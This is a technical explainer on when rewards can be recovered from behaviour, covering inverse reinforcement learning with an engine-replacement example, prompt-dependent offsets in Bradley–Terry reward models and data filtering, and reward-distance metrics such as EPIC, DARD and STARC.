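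Choices between lotteries can reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between returns, though not their scale, without relying on people's mistakes. If someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability 0.4 and C otherwise, then B's return is 40% of the way from C's to A's. This method requires people to rank lotteries by expected return, which many don't do.

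### Fixing one action's reward

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward of one action, the *anchor action*, in every state. In Rust's model, the anchor action is replacing the engine. An analyst who sets its reward to zero can recover all the other rewards in three steps, which Kang takes from Magnac and Thesmar.

1. **Find the differences between Q-values.** The Q-value of an action minus the Q-value of the anchor is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For running instead of replacing, this is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for a new engine and log(0.5/0.5) = 0 for a worn one.
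2. **Find the value of each state.** With an anchor reward of zero, the formula for r(s, a) becomes V(s) = −log π(anchor|s) + γE[V(s′)], where s′ is the state after the anchor action. For a new engine, V = 2.30 + 0.5V, so V = 4.61. For a worn engine, V = 0.69 + 0.5 × 4.61 = 3.00.
3. **Subtract the value of the future.** Replacing either engine has a Q-value of 0.5 × 4.61 = 2.30. Adding the differences from the first step gives Q-values of 4.50 for running a new engine and 2.30 for running a worn one. Both actions lead to a worn engine, which contributes 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.50, so the rewards are 3.00 and 0.80.

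This is reward A in the earlier table. The operator replaces worn engines half the time even though running them earns more that month, because a replacement also provides a new engine for the next month.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because any noisily rational behaviour fits some reward with an anchor of zero. But the recovered rewards equal the true ones only if the reward assumed for the anchor is correct. If replacing an engine costs 2 in both states, every recovered reward is 2 too high, which doesn't affect comparisons between actions. But if replacing a worn engine costs 1 more than replacing a new one, the true reward is B, and the analyst misjudges the relative benefit of running new and worn engines.

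*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* extends this method from a single action to an average over several. An analyst who has measured the average reward of some reference policy in each state can use those averages in place of an anchor. This is useful when no single action has an obvious reward.

### Watching the agent in more than one environment

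Another option is to observe agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Suppose a second operator has the same rewards as the first but cares only about the current month, so that γ = 0. This operator's choices reveal the immediate differences between running and replacing:

| Second operator | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces new engines | 4.7% | 2.9% | 10% |
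| Replaces worn engines | 31% | 21% | 50% |

If the second operator replaces 4.7% of new engines, running one must be better than replacing it by log(0.953/0.047), or about 3.00, in the current month. For the first operator, the difference was 2.20. The missing 0.80 must come from later months. It is half the difference in value between a new engine and a worn one, which is therefore 1.61. Substituting this into the formula for r(s, a) gives reward A, apart from an unknown constant. The result also shows that the two replacement costs are equal, which the anchor method had to assume.

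Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two environments is enough to recover a reward up to a constant if the environments are *value-distinguishing*. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states this condition in terms of potentials. Each environment has its own set of shaping terms that leave behaviour the same. If both sets share a term other than a constant, behaviour in the two environments cannot rule that term out.

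Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. They build a matrix from the transition probabilities and discount factors, with one row for each state and action and two columns for each state. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that all but one of its columns are linearly independent. For the two operators, the rank is 3, so the reward is identifiable up to a constant.

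In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. The reward was also recovered in a grid of 100 squares, either by changing how often the agent slipped or by changing only its discount factor. The experts were simulated and followed the model exactly.

However, Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything the agent does. Like the forecaster's rain bonus, a bonus for every action on rainy days leaves behaviour the same in every climate, so we cannot infer its size from behaviour. In their example, an investment model with 400 states in which a firm's productivity varies by itself, the rank was 552 instead of 799.

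An analyst can recover more of the reward by restricting its form. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, remaining capital and new investment. Under this assumption, the two experts' behaviour determined the weights exactly. Even the additive constant was fixed, because no weighted sum of these quantities is the same in every state.

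Environments that differ only slightly may satisfy the rank condition but require far more data. If the second operator had a discount factor of 0.4 instead of 0, the predicted share of worn engines replaced would be 46.5% under reward A and 44.4% under reward B, a gap of 2 percentage points instead of 10. Rolland and colleagues also warn that errors in the estimated transition probabilities can make the rank test pass when it should fail, and they give a stricter test that accounts for these errors.

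### Assuming that the reward depends only on the state

If the reward in each state is the same for every action, most potentials are ruled out, because shaping usually makes the reward depend on the action. The exceptions are potentials whose expected next value, E[Φ(s′)], is the same for every action in each state. If only constant potentials have this property, a single expert's behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is the same condition as for identifying the reward from two experts who differ only in their discount factors.

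Unlike an anchor, this assumption can conflict with the data. Running either kind of engine leads to a worn one, and replacing it leads to a new one. If the reward depended only on the state, the operator would replace both kinds equally often. The observed replacement rates of 10% and 50% rule this out.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a popular algorithm, AIRL, around the idea of separating the reward from the potential. It trains two programs against each other. A *discriminator* tries to tell the expert's moves from a learner's moves, and the learner tries to make its moves look like the expert's. The discriminator gives each move a score,

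f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is meant to be the reward and h is a potential. It estimates the probability that a move came from the expert as e^f / (e^f + π(a|s)), where π is the learner's policy. Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the best estimate is ½ for every move, so f = log π(a|s).

By itself, this gives the analyst nothing new. As Kang notes, log π(a|s) is the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities, which an ordinary classifier could estimate. The analyst gains something only if f can be split into g and h in just one way. Kang proves that g equals the true reward plus a constant under four conditions, and that each condition is necessary for the proof.

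The reward must depend only on the state. If it can also depend on the action, every shaped version of the reward fits equally well.

The environment must be deterministic. In a random environment, the score contains h(s′) for the state that came next, but log π(a|s) doesn't depend on which state that was, so the two may never match. In 2024, Zhan, Wu and colleagues fixed this mismatch by replacing h(s′) with its estimated average. The reward may still be ambiguous. Suppose one action leads to state 2, and another leads to state 1 or 3 with equal probability. A potential equal to the state's number has an average of 2 for both actions, so it can't be recovered from the action probabilities.

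The states must also be sufficiently connected. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, and these links must join all the states into a single group. For example, a robot on a circular track of ten numbered squares might have to move one square left or right at each step. It would always alternate between even and odd squares, so no link would join the two groups. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to the reward in even squares and subtracting 0.9 in odd squares would not change its behaviour. Letting the robot stay where it is would link the groups and remove this ambiguity.

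Finally, training must continue until the learner matches the expert exactly and the discriminator is optimal. Real training stops before then, so f only approximates log π(a|s).

Fu and colleagues report that AIRL learned rewards that still worked after large changes to the environment, and that it greatly outperformed earlier methods in those tests. Kang's analysis doesn't contradict these results, but it means they may not carry over to environments with random transitions or rewards that depend on actions. Rewards in the engine problem depend on actions, so an anchor is the better choice there.

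### When the model of the expert is wrong

All of these methods assume a particular relationship between the expert's reward and behaviour. Skalse and Abate argue that no simple model can fully capture this relationship in people, so it matters in practice whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

The discount factor is a common source of error. Suppose the analyst of the engine problem uses the right anchor but guesses the operator's discount factor:

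| Assumed discount factor | Reward for running a new engine | Reward for running a worn engine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 3.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 3.65 | 1.45 |

Each row reproduces the operator's behaviour exactly under its own assumption, so collecting more of the same data would not reveal a wrong assumption. The error matters when someone uses the reward differently. For example, an operator with a discount factor of 0.5 and the rewards in the last row would replace 37% of worn engines instead of 50%. Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods assume, without saying so, that the expert is short-sighted, as in the first row.

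The problem is worse if people don't discount by a fixed factor. Skalse and Abate cite evidence from psychology that people discount *hyperbolically*, meaning they are impatient about short delays but much less so about long ones. People are also often averse to risk, whereas in most models they care only about the average return.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also change the recovered reward a lot, because it depends on the logarithms of probabilities. Suppose the operator replaces only 0.1% of new engines, but mistakes in the records raise the recorded rate to 1%. With the correct discount factor and anchor, the recovered reward for running a new engine falls from 10.0 to 6.6. The best policy is the same under both rewards, but the error would mislead someone who wanted to know how much a new engine was worth.

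Experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, which Skalse and Abate cite, confirm that a wrong model of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that improving the model reduces them. A wrong assumption about which options the expert had can also make the inferred reward badly wrong. For example, if the garage closes every December, an analyst who doesn't know this might conclude that the operator hates replacing engines in winter.

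An analyst can't learn both an expert's reward and how the expert makes decisions from behaviour alone. An agent that perfectly maximises a reward R behaves just like one that perfectly minimises −R. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest combined explanation of reward and decision-making doesn't reliably rule out such absurd answers. The analyst also needs some outside knowledge about how the expert makes decisions.

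### How much data it takes

The results so far assume unlimited data. With limited data, the probabilities in the formulas are estimates. If an analyst has 1,000 observations of each kind of engine, the typical error in the recovered reward for running a new engine is about 0.15. With 100 times as many of each, the error falls to about 0.015.

Problems with many states need machine learning to estimate the policy and the transition probabilities, and the biases in those estimates can be much larger than the random error. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, first released in December 2025, adds a correction that removes the main part of this bias. If the machine-learning estimates improve fast enough with more data, the corrected result converges at the same square-root rate as in the engine example and has the smallest possible random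 error for large samples. Analysts can then put valid confidence intervals around the difference in value between two policies, or around a reward with a chosen normalisation. These intervals assume that the expert's discount factor and the noisily rational model are correct.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how quickly a standard algorithm learns a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that with n expert trajectories, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as does the gap between the learned policy and the best available one in how closely they match the expert's trajectories. Earlier bounds on similar measures of imitation shrank only in proportion to 1/√n.

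The bound counts an error in the weights according to how much it affects behaviour. Some combinations of weights, such as those that amount to potential shaping, may have no effect, and no amount of data can determine them. Others may have only a slight effect, so the bound allows large errors in them. If the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the features, the algorithm still converges at the fast rate, but to the best-fitting reward of that form.

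In deterministic environments with a correct model, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no other method can do substantially better. With random transitions, their algorithm may need more data than necessary. Maximum likelihood, which picks the reward that makes the observed actions most probable, might need less, but its optimisation problem may have many false solutions. No one knows whether any practical algorithm can achieve the best rate.

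## Are a reward model's scores comparable across prompts?

To train a reward model, developers usually show people a prompt and two responses and ask which response is better. People don't compare responses to different prompts. The comparisons therefore don't determine the prompt-only term c(x), an amount added to the score of every response to the prompt x. This term doesn't affect how responses to the same prompt rank against each other, but it can strongly affect which responses developers select when they use the scores to pick the best 30% of a dataset that covers thousands of prompts.

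### What the comparisons determine

Most reward models rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the previous section's formula for noisy comparisons with β = 1, so the probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

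where y⁺ is the response that people preferred and y⁻ is the other one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

If the two scores are 2 and 1, the predicted probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are 102 and 101, the probability and loss stay the same, because c(x) cancels in the subtraction. For the same reason, c(x) doesn't affect the reward model's accuracy on pairs from the same prompt or *best-of-n selection*, in which a program generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

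The loss depends on the scale of the scores, because the formula links the size of the gap between two scores to how often people make mistakes.

### The best policy under a penalty

Developers often use the reward model to train a language model, with a penalty for departing from a *reference model*, usually the same language model before this stage of training. For each prompt, the policy π should maximise

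Σ π(y|x)·r(x, y) − β·Σ π(y|x)·log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where the sums run over all responses. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from the reference model's policy, π_ref. Here β is the weight of the penalty, so a larger β makes the policy respond *less* to the reward, the opposite of its role in the formula for a noisily rational policy.

To find the best policy, define

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

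where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x, y) = β·log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β·log Z(x) − β·Σ π(y|x)·log(π(y|x) / π\*(y|x)).

The first term does not depend on π. The sum is the divergence of π from π\*, which is zero if the two policies are the same and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best policy.

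Suppose the reference model gives a good response 20% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time, with rewards of 2 and 0. With β = 1, the best policy gives the good response 65% of the time. Adding 5 to both rewards multiplies every exponential, and therefore Z(x), by e⁵, so the probability stays at 65%. Doubling the rewards raises it to 93%, and halving β has the same effect because the formula depends only on the ratio r/β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses the same way and still lead to different policies, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out.

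The two results about prompt-only terms come from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). They call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. In their first lemma, they prove that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, which they describe as a well-known property of such preference models. In their second, they prove that equivalent rewards have the same best policy under the penalty. Adding such a function is one-step potential shaping, with the prompt as the starting state. *From r to Q* (2024) extends the equivalence to potential shaping between the tokens of a response.

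Their training method, DPO, uses this freedom. It replaces r(x, y) in the Bradley–Terry loss with the expression above, in terms of π\* and π_ref. The term β·log Z(x), which would take a great deal of computation to calculate, cancels because it depends only on the prompt. Developers can then train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that the same cancellation works when an entropy bonus replaces the penalty.

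The remaining term, β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), is a canonical form of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every equivalence class contains a reward of this form. In this form, exp(r/β) must average 1 over the reference model's responses to each prompt. In the example, the rewards of 2 and 0 become 1.18 and −0.82. A developer who compared these values across prompts would be measuring how far each response stands out from the reference model's usual responses to its prompt, not how good it is.

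### A filter across prompts

In this example, a developer has two responses to an easy prompt and two to a hard one, and keeps the two of the four with the highest scores (in bold). People rated all four responses on a single scale.

| Response | Rating | Score | Score with 4 added for the hard prompt | Score minus the prompt's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, A | 4 | **2** | 2 | **0.5** |
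| Easy prompt, B | 3 | **1** | 1 | −0.5 |
| Hard prompt, C | 2 | 0 | **4** | **0.5** |
| Hard prompt, D | 1 | −1 | **3** | −0.5 |
| Average rating of the two kept | | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

All three sets of scores predict that people prefer A to B, and C to D, 73% of the time. They have the same loss on any comparisons within a prompt, yet each leads to a different dataset. A fixed threshold has the same problem. If the developer accepts every response with a score above 0.75, they accept A and B under the first set of scores, all four responses under the second, and none under the third.

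Subtracting each prompt's average score removes any term that depends only on the prompt. Some training algorithms do this within each group of responses, where it barely affects the learner's incentives because they only compare responses to the same prompt. Using the adjusted scores to filter responses across prompts, however, assumes that responses to every prompt are equally good on average.

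### What happened when researchers subtracted the averages

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tests whether real reward models' scores are comparable across prompts. Its protocol scores a pool of responses to many prompts, keeps the top 30%, and measures the average quality of those responses with outside ratings. It reports accuracy within prompts separately.

The main test used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset, with four responses to each. One person had rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The researchers estimated each prompt's average score from twelve extra responses, six from each of two small language models, and subtracted that average from the scores of the original four. The subtraction leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged. Choosing responses at random gave an average rating of 2.83, and choosing by the ratings themselves gave 3.73.

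| Reward model | Trained on | Rating of kept set, original scores | Rating after subtracting averages | Kept responses replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 3.27 | 2.94 | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 3.24 | 2.98 | 50% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 3.20 | 3.05 | 38% |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 3.33 | 3.20 | 28% |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | 3.13 | 31% |
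| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 3.31 | 3.25 | 23% |

Every model selected worse responses after the subtraction, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The three models trained on pairs lost roughly 40% to 75% of their advantage over random selection, and the three trained on ratings lost 14% to 33%. The models also differ in other ways, so six are too few to attribute this difference to the training data. Two closed models that rated the responses directly, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22 points.

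The subtraction did harm because some HelpSteer prompts really do have better responses than others, and it shifted the kept set toward prompts with poor responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also calculated the best set each model could have selected without changing its ranking within any prompt. With the original scores, choosing better how many responses to keep from each prompt would have gained 0.36 to 0.48 points. Ranking responses perfectly within each prompt would then have added only 0.04 to 0.06.

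Results on other kinds of data were mostly similar. On instructions that a program can check, such as word limits, the share of kept responses that followed them fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. On summaries of news articles, the kept set clearly got worse for four of the six models and hardly changed for one. The size of the loss also depends on which language model wrote the extra responses, since six from a third model caused a smaller loss than six from either of the original two.

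### Better rankings, worse selection

Comparing finished reward models cannot show what training on average ratings contributes, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained their own. They started from a loss that penalises the squared error between scores and ratings. For the responses to one prompt, this error splits into two parts:

average of (error − average error)² + (average score − average rating)².

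If the ratings are 4 and 3 and the scores are 2 and 1, the first part is 0, because the scores differ by the same amount as the ratings, and the second part is 4. The researchers trained one version with both parts, one with the average ratings shuffled between prompts, and one without the second part. They trained each version five times on 5,239 prompts, using two sizes of the open model Qwen3, and tested the results on 1,123 new prompts.

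| Training target for the average | Accuracy within prompts, 1.7B | Rating of kept set, 1.7B | Accuracy within prompts, 0.6B | Rating of kept set, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct average | 75.3% | **3.35** | 73.4% | **3.30** |
| Shuffled average | 74.7% | 3.23 | 73.7% | 3.18 |
| None | **76.1%** | 3.23 | **74.2%** | 3.20 |

At both sizes, the version with no target for the average was the most accurate at ranking responses to the same prompt, but it selected a worse set than the version with correct averages. The differences in selection were about 0.1 points and had the same direction in every matched pair of runs. A developer who chose between these models by their accuracy on pairs would have picked the worse one for filtering data.

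In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on preference pairs, including an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At the larger size, the set it kept had a rating of 3.04, compared with 3.22 for the model trained on correct averages. This comparison isolates the effect of the averages less well, because the model trained on them was also slightly more accurate within prompts.

A better-rated dataset may not produce a better language model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained language models on data filtered with either the original or the centred scores, and judges found no difference between the two groups. Models in both groups won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the starting model, so the experiment may have been too weak to reveal a difference.

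Conversely, a scorer can do well across prompts and badly within them. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 within prompts. Using them to pick the best of four responses captured just 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. Much of the overall agreement came from identifying which prompts had good responses, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt. GPT-5 also gave both responses the same score in two thirds of the pairs.

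### Why a free term can still be informative

Subtracting the prompt-only terms made selection worse, so in practice they carry information about quality, even though the Bradley–Terry loss would be just as low if they were random numbers. The effect was clearest in a version of the model retrained with no target for the average. Its loss did not reward correct averages, but subtracting them still made selection worse by 0.16 points, compared with only 0.07 for the retrained model with shuffled averages.

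Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, found a related regularity in the average reward of responses to a prompt. They generated 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts with five language models and calculated the average reward. For one reward model trained on pairs, a simple linear formula applied to a numerical summary of the prompt explained 46% to 59% of the variation in this average on new prompts. In theory, the average need not be predictable at all, because it includes the arbitrary c(x).

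They suggest, but do not test, that the cause is how developers build reward models. A reward model starts as a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, and its own training data contain many prompts with only a few responses each, so using one scale for all prompts may be the easiest way to generalise. For example, it might learn from comparisons to subtract 1 from a response's score for a factual error. If it applies the same rule everywhere, it will give low scores to all the responses to a prompt that leads every model into errors, even though no comparison required this. Alternatively, some responses, such as refusals, may get low scores whatever the prompt.

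A predictable term may still be a bad guide to quality. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used their predictions to send each prompt to the most suitable language model, and this worked well. But this method compares models answering the same prompt, so c(x) cancels there too, and its success does not show that scores are comparable across prompts.

*Poolwise* gives more direct but mixed evidence. Across HelpSteer prompts, the six reward models' average scores had correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 with the average human ratings. These fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 when the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, so the useful information depended on reading the response together with its prompt. However, differences between prompts made up 45% to 65% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 26% for the human ratings. Some of this excess looks like bias, because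 in another dataset, HelpSteer2, all the reward models gave lower scores to responses to longer prompts than to responses to shorter ones, while people rated the two groups about equally.

### Ways to fix the prompt-only term

**Absolute ratings** determine the term directly, because a loss that compares each score with a rating increases when all the scores for a prompt are too high or too low. Using them need not make rankings much worse. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the error in the scores also lowers the upper bound on how often a model can misorder two responses. In the HelpSteer experiment above, adding the correct averages reduced accuracy by less than 1 percentage point.

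The main cost is collecting good ratings. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) avoided paying raters by using real conversations with chatbots. A language model classified each user's next message by level of satisfaction, which gave 186,000 labelled responses. The resulting reward model was better than several models trained on pairs at scoring responses that users liked above ones they disliked, across prompts. The test labels were produced in the same way as the training labels, which may have favoured it. In the *Poolwise* test, its kept set was rated 3.24, no better than those of ordinary reward models.

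Such labels are also fragile. Only about 1% of users' next messages were clearly positive, and some users complained when a chatbot rightly refused a request. Peng and colleagues corrected the labels for 572 of these complaints. The smaller version of their model preferred a proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases with the corrections, but in only 28.5% without them.

**Anchors** ask less of the rater, who only has to say whether a response is above certain fixed levels of quality. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use two levels, τ₁ and τ₂, to learn both the average reward of a response and how much people disagree about it. They assume that opinions of a response follow a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard bell curve that match the shares of people who place the response above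 each level. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

If the levels are 0 and 1, and 84% of people place a response above the first and 50% above the second, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so r and s are both 1. Like the anchor action in the engine problem, the levels provide a fixed point that comparisons lack. Because they are the same for every prompt, the scores can't include an arbitrary term that depends only on the prompt.

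In Fang and colleagues' experiments, though, the anchor labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. If one of those reward models was trained only on pairs, its labels would include its own arbitrary terms. They report better results in training and in best-of-n selection, but best-of-n selection cannot show whether the scores have become comparable across prompts.

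**Centring penalties** need no new labels. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a small multiple of (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² to the loss, which pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. They wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or the lowest of their scores. Suppose the lowest is used, and one model gives responses A and B scores of 1 and 0 while another gives them 0 and 1. Adding 5 to both of the second model's scores leaves the first model's scores the lowest, so A wins. Subtracting 5 instead makes B win. With a centring penalty, an arbitrary constant no longer decides which model's scores are used. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses the same penalty in a reward model for mathematics and reports that it separates good and bad solutions more clearly.

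Centring assumes that every prompt has equally good responses on average, which is the assumption that made selection worse in *Poolwise*. Making the penalty small does not necessarily avoid this. The Bradley–Terry loss does not change when all of a prompt's scores shift by the same amount, so a model that could set each prompt's shift freely would centre every pair exactly, however small the penalty. A real network shares its parameters between prompts, so it may not centre every pair exactly. Centring therefore suits ensembles that choose between responses to one prompt better than it suits filters.

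A developer with some ratings can also try to correct a finished reward model for filtering. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used half of the HelpSteer prompts to learn how much weight to give each prompt's average score, then tested the correction on the other half. The rating of the kept set changed by between −0.01 and +0.02 points, which was not a clear improvement over the original scores.

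## How can two reward functions be compared?

Researchers who test a method for learning rewards often know the true reward, because they wrote it themselves, and want to measure how close the learned reward is to it. Subtracting one table of rewards from the other is misleading, because it counts differences that have no effect on behaviour.

The example with states A and B shows the problem. The table gives the *Euclidean distance* (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) between each reward and the original.

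| Reward | Stop | Go | Finish | Back | Distance | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Go and finish |
| Potential of 5 at B | 1 | 4.5 | −3 | −5 | 8.4 | Go and finish |
| Bonus of 5 for reaching B | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5.0 | Loop for ever |

Adding the harmless potential moves the reward further from the original than adding the bonus that ruins the agent's behaviour. Two rewards can also be very close but rank the plans in opposite orders. For example, if we divide the original rewards by 100 and compare the results with their negatives, the distance is only 0.045. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out both problems in *STARC*.

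Most proposed methods follow the same three steps. They put both rewards into a canonical form, as with scoring rules, then bring them to the same scale, and then measure the distance between them.

### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first of these methods, *equivalent-policy invariant comparison* (EPIC). Let m(s) be the average reward for moving from s to a randomly drawn state with a randomly drawn action, and let m̄ be the average of m(s) over random states. The canonical form is

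C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄.

Potential shaping cancels out of this formula. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward changes m(s) by γΦ̄ − Φ(s), where Φ̄ is the average potential. The terms γm(s′) − m(s) therefore cancel the shaping except for a constant, which the last term removes.

In the example, we can treat the end of the run as a third state and draw all three states with equal probability. The formula needs a reward for each of the nine pairs of states, although only four pairs are real moves. If the original reward is 0 for the other five, then m is 0.33 for A, 0.67 for B and 0 for the end, and m̄ is 0.33. The canonical reward for finishing is 2 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.67 − 0.9 × 0.33 = 1.03.

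| Reward | Stop | Go | Finish | Back | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | −0.03 | 1.03 | −0.67 | 0 |
| Potential of 5 at B | 0.37 | −0.03 | 1.03 | −0.67 | 0 |
| Bonus of 5 for reaching B | −1.30 | 3.30 | −0.63 | −2.33 | 0.67 |

The last column is the *Pearson distance*, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of canonical rewards. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the correlation, so it does not change the distance either. The distance is 0 when ρ is 1, about 0.71 when the rewards are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are opposites. The bonus has a correlation of 0.09 with the original, so it is almost as far away as an uncorrelated reward.

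The user also has to choose a *coverage distribution*, which sets how much each move counts in the correlation. In the table, the four real moves count equally.

EPIC does not use the transition probabilities, so it can detect differences that matter only in a new environment. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a small grid with a cliff. Both rewards have the same best path if every move succeeds, but if the agent can slip, one of them makes it worth accepting a small penalty to stay away from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

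### Rewards for moves that cannot happen

EPIC ignores the transition probabilities, so its averages include rewards for impossible moves. A learned reward can assign almost any value to a move that never occurred in its training data. Suppose a learned reward is correct for all four possible moves in the example but assigns 6 to staying in B, which the agent cannot do. The agent's behavior doesn't change, but the EPIC distance is 0.60.

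Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, address this with the *dynamics-aware reward distance* (DARD). It replaces most of the randomly drawn states with states that could actually come next:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, ·, S″) − R(s, ·, S′) − γR(S′, ·, S″)].

Here S′ is a state that could follow s, S″ is a state that could follow s′, and the dots stand for random actions. The final step is again to compute the Pearson distance. In the example, the reward for staying in B never enters the formula, so the distance is 0.

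Some impossible moves remain, because S″ follows s′ and may not be able to follow S′. For instance, when the agent goes from A to B, S′ could be the end of the run and S″ could be A. DARD then uses a reward for moving from the end back to A.

### STARC

Neither method removes S′-redistribution, but *standardised reward comparison* (STARC) does. It is a family of distances, and each member has three parts:

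1. a linear canonical form that is the same for two rewards exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution
2. a measure of size, by which each canonical reward is divided unless it is zero everywhere
3. a measure of distance between the results, which must stay within constant factors of an ordinary norm such as Euclidean distance.

The main canonical form in the paper is *value-adjusted levelling* (VAL). The user picks any fixed policy π and calculates

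c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where V is the value under π, and S′ is the state that actually follows. This is just the advantage of action a under π.

Suppose π chooses each action half the time. The values of A and B under the original reward are 1.19 and 1.54, so the advantages of stop, go, finish and back are −0.19, 0.19, 0.46 and −0.46. With the bonus, they are −3.33, 3.33, −0.95 and 0.95. Dividing each list by its Euclidean length and measuring the distance between the results gives 1.33, on a scale from 0 to 2. EPIC's formula is equivalent to halving such a distance, which would give 0.67 here, about the same as before.

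| | EPIC | DARD | STARC with VAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes it ignores | Potential shaping, scaling | Potential shaping, scaling | Potential shaping, scaling, S′-redistribution |
| What the user must know about transitions | Nothing | A model of them, which can be learned | How to sample them |
| Uses rewards for impossible moves | Yes | Some | No |
| What the user chooses | Distributions of states, actions and moves | Distributions of actions and moves | A policy, a measure of size and a measure of distance |
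| Upper limit on regret | Yes, relative to the size of the reward numbers | None proved | Yes, relative to the range of possible returns |
| Lower limit on regret | No | No | Yes |

### What a distance says about regret

The *regret* of a policy is how much less return it earns than a better policy, measured by the true reward. An agent trained on the bonus loops forever and earns 0 under the original reward, while the best plan earns 1.8. The agent's regret is therefore 1.8, the largest possible in this example.

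Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret. Let D be the EPIC distance between rewards R₁ and R₂, and let J₁ be the expected return under R₁. If π₁ and π₂ are optimal policies for the two rewards, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ 16K·‖R₁‖₂·D / (1 − γ).

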